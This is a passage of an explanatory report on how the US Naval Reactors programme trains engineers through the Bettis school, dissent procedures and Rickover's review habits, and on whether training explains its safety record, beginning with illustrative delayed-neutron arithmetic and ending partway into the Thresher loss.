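Real reactors are controllable because some neutrons appear late. In uranium-235, about 0.65 percent of neutrons come from the decay of radioactive fission fragments instead of directly from fission. In this example, the fragments decay at a rate of 0.08 per second, so these neutrons appear an average of 12.5 seconds after fission.

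With a reactivity of 0.001, the neutrons that appear immediately are not enough to sustain the reaction. They fall short by 0.0065 minus 0.001, or 0.0055, in each generation. A single delayed neutron therefore starts a chain that dies out after producing about 182 neutrons in total (1 ÷ 0.0055). Those 182 neutrons leave behind about 1.18 new fragments (182 × 0.0065). Each fragment that decays is thus replaced by 1.18 others, a gain of 0.18. Because the fragments decay at 0.08 per second, their number grows at 0.08 × 0.18, or about 0.0145 per second. In symbols, with β for the delayed fraction, ρ for the reactivity and λ for the decay rate:

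growth time ≈ (β − ρ) ÷ (λ × ρ) = 0.0055 ÷ (0.08 × 0.001) ≈ 69 seconds

Power also jumps by about 18 percent in the first few hundredths of a second. After one second, it is up by about 20 percent instead of by a factor of 22,000.

This protection weakens quickly as reactivity rises. At a reactivity of 0.003 the growth time falls to about 15 seconds, and at 0.006 to about one second. Above 0.0065 the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. At 0.0075 the growth time is again about a tenth of a second.

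Suppose one specialist wants to alter a pump in a way that could, in a fault, send colder water into the core, and another wants to change the mechanism that moves the control rods. Each calculates that the worst fault in their own equipment would add a reactivity of 0.003, so that power would grow by a factor of *e* in 15 seconds, and each finds that acceptable. If both faults happened together, they would add 0.006, and power would grow by the same factor in about a second. Doubling the reactivity would cut the time available to respond by far more than half. Neither specialist could see this danger by studying only their own equipment.

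The pump engineer also needs to know how water temperature affects reactivity. If each degree Celsius of cooling added 0.0002, again an illustrative figure, water 5 degrees colder would add 0.001, and water 33 degrees colder would use up the whole margin of 0.0065. Warming has the opposite, stabilising effect, so a rise of 5 degrees would cancel an added reactivity of 0.001. Engineers who work on pumps, structures, materials or controls can all affect reactivity, so each must be able to express a proposed change in terms of it.

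### Who sets the syllabus, who teaches and who pays

The laboratory runs the school, and Naval Reactors is the customer. According to Krahn, a small permanent staff kept the school running while working engineers from the laboratory taught most of the courses, so that the material stayed current with technology.

A more recent but undated job advertisement from the laboratory, *Full-Time Instructor*, is for a post at the "Reactor Engineering School". It leaves out the word Bettis, but the level, the subjects and the "Naval Reactors students" all match, so this is very probably the same school. The instructor teaches graduate courses in nuclear engineering, mechanical engineering or materials science, both in person and remotely. The instructor also revises the curriculum to meet the needs of Naval Reactors, its field office at the laboratories, and the laboratories, and consults experts at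 the programme's main contractors to keep the courses up to date.

These sources suggest that Naval Reactors decides what its engineers need to know, and that laboratory employees turn those needs into courses and teach them. The postgraduate school, for instance, refers to the office's educational requirements. No public document names the person who gives final approval to the syllabus. Headquarters very likely approves it, but this is an inference from how much else it approves in the programme.

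A contractor's employees teach the government engineers who will later judge the contractor's work. But the arrangement helps headquarters match its contractors' expertise, as Krahn's idea of technical direction requires. Crawford (1996), in *An Assessment Concerning Safety at Defense Nuclear Facilities*, reported that opponents of closer government direction often complained that it made able professionals at the laboratories answer to less able officials. Crawford, the former deputy manager of Naval Reactors, had by then joined the federal board that oversees safety at defence nuclear sites. Six months of instruction from the laboratory's own experts narrows the gap in knowledge and weakens that complaint.

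Students may absorb the laboratory's assumptions along with its methods. If everyone at Bettis models a kind of failure in the same mistaken way, the school could pass the mistake on to the reviewers who are supposed to catch it. The headquarters course gave some protection, because senior government staff taught engineers first and could show them what to question. That protection is probably weaker now that the course lasts nine weeks instead of six months. Experienced colleagues at headquarters can still correct a new graduate's habits, and instructors who consult other contractors may bring in different views.

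Funding is the least documented part of the school's arrangements. No public contract or testimony lists a separate budget for the school, but the government almost certainly pays for the teaching because the laboratory's contract is cost-plus. The government also pays the salaries of the officers and civilians it sends. The company would therefore have little to gain from shortening the course or filling it with paying students from elsewhere.

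### Who attends

Officers and civilians from Naval Reactors certainly attend the Bettis school. The postgraduate school offers its special degrees only to Bettis graduates, whom it describes as officers and civilian employees of Naval Reactors. They need a nomination from headquarters to enrol.

The number of engineers the school trains each year is uncertain. About 380 engineers worked at headquarters, according to a Navy page archived in 2012. If they stayed five to ten years on average, the office would have needed roughly 40 to 75 new engineers a year. Only five people were in the group that visited Puget Sound in February 2024, but some of their classmates may have gone to the other shipyard, and more than one class may finish each year.

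There is less agreement about whether anyone else can attend. In the online discussion *Bettis Reactor Engineering School (BRES) Info*, bevans (2017), a college student who was thinking of applying and had never been there, insisted that the school was exclusively for Naval Reactors engineers. A former Bettis worker replied that he did not remember a school as such and supposed that students had to be laboratory employees or members of the Navy. Neither comment is strong evidence.

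The advertisement for an instructor is better evidence, and it contradicts bevans. It mentions "other full-time and part-time students" in addition to those from Naval Reactors. An engineer working at the laboratory would have reason to study part-time, unlike an officer sent to Pittsburgh for six months. Some secondary accounts also include the laboratory's engineers among the students. Bettis engineers therefore probably take at least some of the courses, but whether they complete the whole programme, including the design project, is unknown.

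There is even less evidence about Knolls. No public source names a Knolls engineer as a student at the Bettis school or describes an equivalent design school at Knolls. Remote teaching would let engineers in Schenectady take a Bettis course without moving, and the school now has to serve the needs of both laboratories. Those facts make attendance from Knolls plausible today, when one company runs both sites, but they are not evidence either way about the decades when General Electric ran Knolls and Westinghouse ran Bettis. Joint attendance by government and company engineers is poorly documented for the Bettis school at any date, although it is well documented for the Oak Ridge school in the 1950s.

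### How the laboratories train their own people

Bettis and Knolls employees train together to operate reactors. Recruits to the laboratories' operations programme take the six-month course at Nuclear Power School, then spend nine months in mostly practical training. According to the U.S. Navy's *Nuclear Power Training Unit* page, the Charleston unit teaches civilians from both laboratories alongside officers and enlisted sailors.

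Design engineers also receive local training for particular needs. Silvestri (2019), in *BOCES Provides Crash Course for Knolls Atomic Power Lab Engineers, Designers*, reported that a dozen engineers and mechanical designers from Knolls spent a week learning to weld at a public vocational school near Schenectady. The course was meant to show them how hard it is for a welder or machinist to make what a drawing specifies. Such training can improve designs but has little to do with a common safety standard.

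The clearest example of a standard shared by both laboratories is the inspection of metal parts. Nance's *The Qualification of NDT Inspection Personnel in the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* describes a system that dates from the years when Westinghouse and General Electric ran the two laboratories. In non-destructive testing (NDT), inspectors look for flaws in metal without damaging it. They may use X-rays, ultrasound, magnetic particles that gather at cracks, or a dye that seeps into them. Naval Reactors had concluded that ordinary industrial inspection was not good enough for its ships.

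Every organisation that carried out these inspections for the programme, military or civilian, had to send people to Bettis to take examinations. Those who passed became examiners and returned to their own shipyard or factory, where they tested the inspectors and periodically checked their work. A single set of examinations at Bettis thus governed inspection across the programme, although most inspectors never went there.

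Bettis shared the work of writing the examinations with Knolls and two other contractors, one part of General Electric and the other part of its rival Westinghouse. Each of the four took the lead on one inspection method and needed the agreement of the other three, then final approval from the Navy's technical representative in Pittsburgh. Before a practical test was given, someone from each contractor inspected the proposed test piece, and their findings set the range of answers that would count as correct.

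For each method, candidates normally spent half a day on a written paper and half a day on practical work. A computer usually drew 50 questions from a bank of at least 150, and candidates could consult the specifications, as they would at work. During the practical test, one of the contractors' administrators watched candidates one at a time and marked technique as well as results. The pass mark was 80 percent on every part, and candidates could not negotiate a higher mark afterwards. The administrators reported problems at the end of each week of testing, and the staff regularly checked for questions that too many candidates got right or wrong.

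Nance worked for Westinghouse at Bettis. The paper describes how the system was meant to work but gives no pass rates and no evidence that inspectors missed fewer flaws because of it. Still, it shows that competing companies could maintain one qualification when the government put one of them in charge, required the others to agree, and kept the final decision for itself.

Reactor design is harder to examine in this way than weld inspection, where several experts can inspect the same weld and compare what they find. Two good engineers may choose different cores to meet the same specification, and both may be right. Some design questions have definite answers, such as whether a core will shut down with one rod stuck out. For the rest, Naval Reactors relies on reviewing what each contractor does. According to Krahn, this review includes how the laboratories select, train and qualify their staff.

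## How is the teaching carried into daily engineering decisions?

Graduates of the Bettis school return to Washington and start writing letters, most of which approve, change or reject proposals from laboratories and shipyards. NASA (2003), which reports on an almost year-long comparison of NASA's safety practices with those of the Navy's submarine programme, describes the school's purpose as giving everyone at headquarters "an equivalent understanding of nuclear engineering as applied in the NR Program". But engineers with the same knowledge can still apply it differently, especially when a deadline is close or a senior colleague disagrees. Naval Reactors addresses this mainly through how it handles letters and disagreements.

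### The pinks

In July 1949 Rickover ordered every stenographer in Code 390 to give him a pink copy of everything they typed, including unfinished drafts. At the end of each day he read these "pinks" and wrote on them, often only a one-word question, an exclamation mark or an insult. He attacked bad grammar, vague terms and clumsy dealings with other offices as well as technical mistakes. One round of criticism was usually enough, though some drafts needed two or three.

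Rickover used the pinks to teach engineers by correcting their real work, usually within a day. He could also stop a poor answer to a laboratory before it became a commitment. According to Duncan, young engineers were drafting most of the correspondence by 1980, and no section head or project manager could intercept or alter a pink. Rickover therefore saw what a new engineer thought, unedited by a supervisor. A similar rule covered the field offices at shipyards and laboratories. The head of an office could comment on an assistant's report, or cross out a minor paragraph as long as it stayed legible, but could not change the wording.

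The system took up a great deal of Rickover's time. Headquarters had 359 people in 1980, and a secretary put a new stack of mail on his desk every few hours. He had the office mail brought to him even in hospital, and sometimes worked on it within hours of an operation.

### Meetings without rank

When a question was important enough, Rickover called in his senior staff to argue about it. He could seldom schedule these meetings in advance, and some turned into shouting matches. He expected everyone to give a frank opinion, whatever their age or rank, and to defend it on technical grounds. He took silence as agreement. People who lost an argument but still believed they were right had to raise the matter again later, even if he shouted at them for it.

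Rickover had served under officers who made technical decisions they did not understand and presented them in a way that nobody dared to object to. In a military office, juniors easily defer to a senior even when they know the decision is wrong. The rule about silence made deference riskier, because someone who had kept quiet could not later claim to have had doubts.

It is less clear how free the arguments were. The naval officer who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book knew Rickover for decades. He recalls that Rickover professed to enjoy technical discussion, but that there was only one ultimate authority. Anyone slow to learn this was likely to lose their job. Duncan describes people who left exhausted and bitter. Those who stayed could presumably bear to argue with Rickover, so they may remember the debates more favorably than most people experienced them.

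### How a letter becomes a decision

By 2003 Naval Reactors had turned these habits into a formal procedure, which NASA describes in detail. The office's director of reactor safety and analysis confirmed that the description was accurate, so it is good evidence of how the office intended the procedure to work. It is weaker evidence of how staff applied the procedure when they were busy.

The procedure starts at a laboratory, where specialists write a letter with their recommendation without first finding out what headquarters would accept. They must record any dissent among their own staff and explain why they did not follow it. If the dissent concerns reactor safety, they must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager. They send the finished letter to headquarters and to interested engineers at the other contractors.

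At headquarters, the engineer responsible for that part of the plant consults colleagues, decides on an answer and drafts the reply. The draft goes to every section with a stake in the matter, and a pink copy still goes to the director, who can put the letter on hold. Each reviewer must be satisfied that the action is sound in the reviewer's own specialty and suitable overall. If the engineers cannot agree, their section heads try to resolve the disagreement. If that fails, those who object write a dissent, and the director either decides or orders more analysis. The laboratory is then expected to object if it thinks the reply is technically wrong.

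Shared schooling matters most for the second point. As the example of the pump and the control rods showed, a specialist cannot judge a change by looking at one part of the plant. NASA noted that Naval Reactors had no separate group of systems engineers, who in other large projects make sure the parts work together. The laboratories did much of that work, and every section had to keep track of how its own part connected with the rest of the plant. A safety section also reviewed proposals, but it had no special veto. This arrangement would be dangerous if most engineers understood only their own equipment.

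### Courses before and after Bettis

The office courses of the early 1950s, which included even clerks, developed into a regular programme. By 1980, according to Duncan, new engineers took a ten-week course at headquarters before they went to Bettis. Krahn says this course lasted six months. The course may have changed, or the two may have counted different things. If Duncan's figure is right, the nine weeks officers now spend in headquarters instruction are close to the old length, and new engineers have lost less early teaching by government staff than Krahn's account suggests.

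The engineers then spent about 25 hours a week in class at the Bettis school, with two hours of outside work for each hour of lectures. About halfway through, they could say which headquarters job they wanted, though Rickover decided. Project officers, who oversaw whole classes of ship, took no newcomers until this point because an engineer without the schooling had nothing to contribute. Some engineers later moved between sections. James Vaughan headed the sections for valves, for chemistry and radiation control, for fuels and materials, and for primary components before he became Rickover's deputy.

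Graduates still made mistakes that the courses should have prevented. Rickover complained that young engineers too often proposed changes to specifications without understanding the reasons for them. He also said they forgot that sailors, not engineers, would run the plants. By 2003 the office was encouraging its staff to write "Why?" documents, which record the reasons for technical decisions. One laboratory planned to film lectures by experts nearing retirement. Headquarters staff also attended frequent briefings, on subjects from corrosion in commercial reactors to experience aboard aircraft carriers returning from sea. The laboratories often taught them technical subjects and methods for tracing the causes of a failure.

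### The written design principles

In 1982 Rickover gave Congress's Joint Economic Committee a list of the programme's main engineering principles, which Duncan reprints. In shortened form, they are:

- Do not commit ships and crews to untried systems.
- Build in enough redundancy that the plant can survive equipment failures without harm to ship or crew.
- Make the plant stable, so that operators need to do little during expected changes.
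- Keep systems simple enough to rely mainly on direct control by operators rather than automatic control.
- Use only materials that experience has proved in the same kind of application, and prefer those that leave the most room for error in manufacture and maintenance.
- Make suppliers put critical components through accelerated life tests.
- Test each new reactor design in a land-based prototype.
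- Train operators on working reactors, not simulators.
- Confirm designs through analysis, full-scale models and tests.
- Use specially trained inspectors during manufacture, and accept only equipment that meets its specification.
- Concentrate on preventing accidents, not just on coping with them.

A hypothetical case shows how one of these could settle a disagreement. Suppose Bettis recommends a new alloy for the tubes in a steam generator. In two years of laboratory tests, it has corroded half as fast as the alloy now in service, and nobody doubts the results. A materials engineer at headquarters objects. The two sides could argue for months about whether two years of tests predict thirty years at sea, and the laboratory would have the advantage because it ran the tests.

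Under the principle on materials, the old alloy stays, mainly because the new one has not yet proved itself in this kind of use. Bettis can still show that the old alloy is failing, or ask to try the new one in a prototype first. The principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, but it does not show that the new alloy is worse. A Bettis engineer who has learned the same principle can anticipate the objection and gather the right evidence before writing. But a better material may wait years for its first use, and a laboratory that expects a refusal may stop proposing new materials.

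Other cases leave more to judgement. One principle favours plants that need little action from operators, while another favours operators over automatic controls. Suppose the flow of cooling water drops and the reactor's power has to fall. An automatic system would spare the operator the work but add complexity and take away direct control. The best answer is often to rely on the natural feedback from warming water, which satisfies both principles. Where natural feedback is not enough, engineers have to decide which principle matters more, because the list does not settle it.

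The principles were also only part of the standard. Naval Reactors had written its safety criteria into a large, mostly classified set of technical requirements, which it updated with lessons from operating reactors. NASA found no single document that set them out. In an earlier account of the same exchange, NASA (2002) reported that for critical equipment the Navy generally specified both the result a contractor had to achieve and the method. NASA had been moving towards contracts that specified the result and left more of the method to the company. Engineers trained in one set of methods are more useful to a customer like the Navy, which prescribes methods, than to one that leaves them to the contractor.

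### Challenger as a teaching case

The best-documented training in the programme after 1990 is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets on an unusually cold morning. The Naval Reactors Historical Association (NR-HA) credits the physicist Richard Feynman with exposing deeper causes: NASA did not understand how the seals behaved, misjudged the risk and paid too much attention to the schedule.

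Starting in 1996, Knolls ran a three-hour seminar, "The Challenger Accident Re-Examined". It drew partly on *The Challenger Launch Decision* by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who argued that engineers and managers had come to accept damage to the seals as normal through a series of small decisions that each looked reasonable at the time. A materials expert from Knolls explained how the joint failed and reviewed the events that led to the launch. The laboratory's general manager then led a discussion of the lessons, especially the need for managers to seek out minority opinions.

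Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the seminar's 143rd session on 15 May 2003, three and a half months after NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. The director of Naval Reactors and the head of Knolls told them that nobody had changed the seminar because of Columbia or for NASA's benefit. By then, according to NASA, more than 5,000 people in the naval programme had taken it, an average of about 35 a session. Headquarters had only about 380 staff, so most attendees must have come from elsewhere in the programme. The seminar is therefore much better evidence of common safety teaching across organisations than the public information on who attends the Bettis school.

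The accident suited such a mixed audience because nobody in the room had designed the booster, so people could discuss the mistakes without defending their own work. The programme also used the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and a fatal accident at SL-1, a small Army reactor. NASA gives no evidence on whether people who took the seminar raised more objections afterwards.

NASA's team found that the agency did not require all its programme and project managers to take formal, recurring training in system safety and safety-critical decisions. They suggested making such training mandatory, using failures such as Challenger and the loss of the submarine *Thresher* as examples, and having managers act out decisions in which someone with a minority view struggles to be heard.

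Training was only one of many differences between the two organisations. NASA described naval reactors as having large safety margins and failing slowly, while some shuttle failures could become catastrophic very quickly. The naval programme had more than 5,400 reactor-years of operating experience to learn from. It also set requirements that its contractors could meet and rarely allowed exceptions, whereas NASA often set ambitious goals and issued waivers when a design fell short.

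### Can training do what rules cannot?

The main argument for this teaching is that no one can write a rule for every case. A rule covers the situations its author foresaw, and an inspector checks whether people followed it. Engineers who understand the reasons for a rule can also recognise when it does not fit, or when two acceptable changes are dangerous together.

Naval Reactors organised its audits partly on this basis, expecting the engineer responsible for a requirement to join the team that checked how a laboratory or shipyard was applying it. NASA contrasted this with sending an auditor who has a checklist but may not know the subject in detail. The engineer could see when a shipyard was following the words of a requirement but missing its purpose, or when the requirement itself was poor.

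At the reactor controls, however, Rickover wanted exact obedience. When operators started a new core in 1977 at Shippingport, a civilian power station under his supervision, they had to follow the written procedure word for word and finish each step before starting the next. Only certain people could sign the checklist, and only for steps they personally knew were complete. Operators may be tired or hurried, and a clever improvisation can put the plant in a state nobody has analysed. A reviewer in Washington usually has more time and is often deciding what the procedure should be.

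Operators also need some judgement. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, told NASA that people had to follow procedures strictly, but stop work and have it re-engineered if conditions did not match the procedure. A procedure cannot list every possible mismatch, so somebody has to understand the plant well enough to notice one. Training is therefore needed alongside rules, but it cannot replace them.

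Expertise also achieves little if nobody acts on it. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers who studied the foam that had struck the shuttle during launch were well led and had the right expertise, but had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The Board also warned against responding to an accident by only fixing the broken part and retraining or replacing the person responsible, because the organisation's own faults would remain.

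### Shared blind spots

A common education can also leave everyone ignorant of the same things. If Bettis taught a mistake, every reviewer of a letter could miss it, so three signatures would be closer to one independent check than to three.

Long careers in a single office make this more likely. Of the 21 section heads Duncan lists for 1982, half had been in the programme for at least 24 years, and the newest for 12. Rickover's policy of hiring new graduates had also kept out most people with experience elsewhere. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's checks and balances had given way to detailed processes that produced masses of data and "unwarranted consensus". An earlier review had called the shuttle programme's culture too insular. NASA's engineers were also highly trained, and Vaughan's account of Challenger is largely about capable people who learned to see a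 warning sign as normal.

The programme requires dissent, both in the laboratories' recommendations and in the replies from headquarters. When nobody disagrees, managers are supposed to make sure someone still examines the question critically. Bowman said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. Rickover had wanted his staff to be able to argue forcefully for views they opposed, preferably in writing, because weaknesses that people miss in conversation are easier to see on paper.

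This works well when at least one person has a doubt, because it makes the doubt harder to suppress and gives it a route to the director. It helps much less when nobody has one. An engineer told to argue the other side can question assumptions that everyone knows they are making, but probably not one that their shared training never brought to their attention.

People with different training or experience protect better against that. In 2003 one laboratory led each new reactor design while the other reviewed it independently. Serving naval operators commented on changes that affected them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, also examined new naval designs. But NASA's team observed that the more independent reviewers are, the less they tend to know about the details of what they review. The laboratories had the detailed knowledge, and at that time Bechtel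 ran Bettis and Lockheed Martin ran Knolls. Now that one company runs both, their engineers may share more assumptions.

Duncan describes a problem that the system missed. A series of minor problems had occurred at one site, and everyone involved knew about some of them, but neither the field representatives nor the engineers in Washington connected them. An investigation eventually showed that the manager was struggling with the work and that the situation had become serious. The representatives and engineers were trained and reported constantly to a director who demanded argument, but none of them had seen enough of the pattern to object.

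## Did the training cause the safety record?

Officials have credited training with keeping the Navy's reactors safe. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary*, Hruby said that a commitment to rigorous training shows in the programme's "near flawless safety record". She was speaking in Charleston, where operators train, as head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that includes Naval Reactors. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* instead attributes the record to Rickover's perfectionism. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program credits central technical leadership, thorough training, conservative design and operation, and a demand for excellence. These differences matter to anyone who wants to copy the programme, because a school is easier to copy than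 Rickover's perfectionism or decades of cautious design.

### What the record counts

By the end of 2024, naval reactors had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years, the total years of operation across all reactors. The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, which repeats the programme's figures, gives a newer total of more than 7,700. Reactor-years measure exposure to risk better than the 179 million miles officials usually quote, because a reactor running in port adds no miles.

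The programme says that it has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The Department of Energy's looser wording could allow for an accident that harmed nobody. Neither defines "reactor accident". The loss of a ship does not count as one, so the record excludes the sinking of two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, in the 1960s with 228 people aboard.

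Radiation doses are a finer measure of safety. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports that people in the fleet received an average of 0.006 rem in 2025 and shipyard workers 0.009 rem. The companion report by Mueller and colleagues gives an average of 0.005 rem at the laboratories and prototypes. The federal limit is 5 rem a year, and nobody in the programme has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The total dose for the fleet and shipyards in 2025 was about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, even though the Navy now operates 17 percent more nuclear ships and has about three times as many in overhaul.

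Training probably contributed to that fall, but the figures cannot show how much. Much of the dose comes from specks of metal that wear or corrode off the plant, become radioactive in the core and settle in the pipes. Designers can reduce the dose by choosing different metals, planners by shortening a job, and workers by doing the job correctly the first time. The Navy had already been running a formal operator school for ten years when doses peaked.

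Counts of mistakes would be more useful, but Naval Reactors has repeatedly widened its definition of a "radiological incident" to include smaller faults as performance improved. This gives managers a steady supply of problems to correct, but Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the counts useless for measuring progress over time. To compare years, they use a Department of Energy rule that requires an investigation board when someone receives 10 rem or more from a source outside the body. The programme has never had such a case, so this measure cannot show whether a new course made any difference.

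Naval Reactors also collects and publishes most of these figures itself, though outside agencies have checked some of them. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found that dose records at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard were complete and accurate. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, finished a 14-month review of the laboratories and prototypes. It concluded that they measured and reported doses accurately, and that doses were lower overall than at commercial plants and other Department of Energy sites. Both reviews are more than thirty years old, and neither identified what caused the low doses.

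Since 2023 Naval Reactors has also excluded new veterans' claims from its main table of radiation injuries, because it believes that the Department of Veterans Affairs approves them without scientific grounds. In 2025 alone veterans filed 1,640 claims and won 128, while the main table lists 73 successful claims since the programme began. The Navy may well be right to doubt that radiation caused these illnesses, since 89 percent of the 2025 claims involved lifetime doses below 1 rem. It discloses the excluded numbers in a footnote, but a reader who looked only at the table would miss a large rise in successful claims.

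### How surprising is a record without accidents?

Civilian power reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five large ones have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one for every 4,000 reactor-years. At the same rate, the naval programme's 7,700 reactor-years would have produced 1.9 accidents on average, and the chance of none at all would be:

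*e*^(−7,700 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.15

A fleet no safer than the world's civilian reactors would therefore have had about a one in seven chance of having no accidents. If Fukushima counts as one accident, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors, the chance rises to about three in ten. The comparison is rough, since naval reactors are smaller than civilian ones and change power more often. But it suggests that the absence of accidents is consistent with a fleet only slightly safer than civilian reactors, as well as with one that is far safer. The low doses and the outside reviews are better evidence that the programme is well run.

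Naval reactors can fail. In 1961 the Soviet submarine K-19 lost the coolant from one of its reactors at sea, and men who improvised a repair died of radiation sickness. In 1985 an uncontrolled chain reaction during the refuelling of another Soviet submarine, K-431, killed ten people. Soviet crews had training too, but their ships also differed from American ones in design and workmanship, so comparing the two navies cannot isolate the effect of training.

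### Rival explanations

Everyone who takes the programme's courses has first passed its selection, so the trainees might have been able enough to do nearly as well with less teaching. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself, and Houston still interviews hundreds. But these interviews probably did little to raise the ability of the intake. According to the foreword to Duncan's book, they seldom touched on nuclear engineering, and the candidates Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted, since his staff had already screened out the weaker ones. The foreword describes the interviews as a way for Rickover to establish his dominance, which may have prepared people for his demands but didn't test their talent.

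Most operators were never interviewed by a director. Roughly 127,500 of the 158,000 people trained or in training by the end of 2024 were enlisted sailors, and 28,000 were officers. Enlisted sailors also have to meet high academic standards, so selection remains a serious explanation for the safety record, even if the interviews are not.

A single customer, Naval Reactors, controls the designs, and this probably explains more of the safety record than selection does. Naval Reactors can reject a design or a component, and the foreword to Duncan's book says Rickover had completed installations torn out on mere suspicion of a fault. The resulting reactors are naturally stable, and their fuel holds in the radioactive products of fission. Both features protect people without any action from a trained operator.

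Approval depends on the competence of the people who give it, however, and the Bettis school trains many of them. If control over design explains the record, the school may deserve some of the credit, but it cannot explain the early years. The Navy had put more than twenty nuclear submarines to sea by the end of 1962, and the engineers who approved their reactors had learned the subject at Oak Ridge, at MIT or in the office. If the Bettis school opened in the 1960s or later, the programme was already free of reactor accidents before the school existed.

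Control also includes much more than approving designs. Mueller and colleagues list seven layers of protection for work with radiation. The first is training. The others are written procedures that workers must follow word for word, technicians who watch the work, separate staff who keep the dose records, internal audits, a resident government representative at each shipyard, and inspections from headquarters. The programme uses all seven together, so nobody can tell from its results what would happen if one were weaker.

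The Navy's use of few reactor types may also help explain its safety record. Since it gave up the sodium-cooled plant in the submarine *Seawolf*, all its nuclear-powered ships have used pressurised-water reactors. It also reuses designs. NAVSEA counts 562 reactor cores of 33 designs, or about 17 of each. (The programme's 2025 overview gives only 457 cores, or about 14 of each.) When engineers find a fault in one of the 62 Los Angeles-class submarines, they can look for it in the others. Repetition also makes training more useful, because operators and reviewers work with familiar equipment. But the early fleet had no reactor accidents either, even though it had few repeated designs and little experience to draw on.

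Long tenure may explain part of the safety record. Naval Reactors has had only eight directors since 1948. Rickover served for more than 33 years, and most of his successors for seven or eight. People who stay that long see the results of their decisions, and they learn far more at work than any course can teach. An engineer with 24 years of service who attended the Bettis school spent about 2 percent of that time there. Tenure is a weaker explanation for safe operation at sea, where crews change constantly and many sailors leave after their first enlistment, so the Navy has to rely much more on formal training.

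Ample money may also help explain the safety record. Houston asked Congress for $2.12 billion for Naval Reactors for the 2025 fiscal year, or about $22 million for each operating reactor. That sum also pays for new designs and replacement buildings, but excludes most of what the Navy spends on its ships. According to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion*, the laboratory contracts awarded in 2018 were worth about $30 billion over ten years if the government used every option. This money lets engineers build prototypes and take apart spent cores to check their predictions against what happened at sea. A poorer programme might have to skip such tests however well it trained its staff. However, large budgets don't guarantee safety, since the space shuttle programme also spent billions of dollars a year and lost two crews.

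Naval Reactors publishes no list of the reactor faults that its crews and engineers catch in time. Secrecy could therefore hide many near misses, but probably not a large accident. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) describes regular sampling of water, sediment and marine life in the harbours that nuclear ships use. A Department of Energy laboratory checks samples from each harbour at least once a year, and the Environmental Protection Agency's own surveys of American harbours have agreed with the Navy's. Secrecy does little to explain the safety record, but it keeps outsiders from working out what caused it.

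Most of these explanations depend on one another. Money pays for training, long careers make it more worthwhile, and control over designs requires trained people. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the safety record each one accounts for. It is easier to ask what happens when one is missing, and the programme's early history provides an example.

### Bettis and Knolls

Westinghouse and General Electric both sent engineers to Oak Ridge, so they had access to the same education. Yet Rickover largely succeeded in making individuals personally responsible for results at Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory, and had only limited success at General Electric's Knolls laboratory. The difference must have come mostly from something other than education.

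Bettis existed to build naval reactors. Its manager, Charles Weaver, ran it as an independent department of Westinghouse, and Rickover fought to keep responsibility for the work in one place. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission's manager in Idaho wanted to handle the construction contracts for the prototype of the *Nautilus* plant. Rickover objected that he could not hold Westinghouse responsible for a plant if someone else hired the builders. After two months they agreed to give the Idaho manager formal authority but leave real control with Westinghouse and Rickover's representative at Bettis.

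Knolls had several jobs. In November 1949 the Commission told General Electric to put plutonium production at Hanford, in Washington State, first, a civilian power reactor designed to produce more fuel than it used second, and the Navy's reactor third. The Commission relied on General Electric to run Hanford, which made it hard to press the company about anything else. When government officials asked for one person to deal with, Guy Suits, the company's vice-president for research, replied that an organisation should be judged by its results and that Knolls was the best laboratory the Commission had.

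The Commission shelved the civilian reactor in the spring of 1950, which freed about half the technical staff at Knolls for naval work. Rickover still had authority only over the submarine project, while another branch of the Commission directed the whole laboratory. General Electric appointed a new manager, William Milton, who impressed Rickover but did not control all of the company's naval work. When Rickover asked for more of the company's engineers, Milton replied that General Electric needed to earn money and would earn none from the submarine reactor.

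An engineer who had trained at Oak Ridge could explain to colleagues at Knolls why a submarine reactor needed a particular kind of pump, but could not give the pump priority over Hanford's needs or decide who would be held responsible for its late delivery. Training without control of the laboratory seems to have given it knowledge that its managers were free to use for other purposes.

The comparison has serious limits. It concerns responsibility and schedules, and offers no evidence that Knolls designed less safe reactors. Knolls was working with liquid sodium while Bettis worked with water, and Knolls's technical director was a physicist who cared more about research and civilian power. Much of the evidence comes from complaints by Rickover, who was not neutral. There is no public count of how many Oak Ridge graduates worked at each laboratory, or in what posts. Most importantly, no laboratory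 had both strong control and untrained engineers, so the comparison can't show how much the training added.

### The loss of *Thresher*

*Thresher*, the first of a new class of attack submarines, sank off New England on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. It had just left Portsmouth Naval Shipyard after months of work and was making a deep test dive. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a seawater pipe had probably burst in the engine room and the spray had shorted electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably formed in the air system and blocked the flow.

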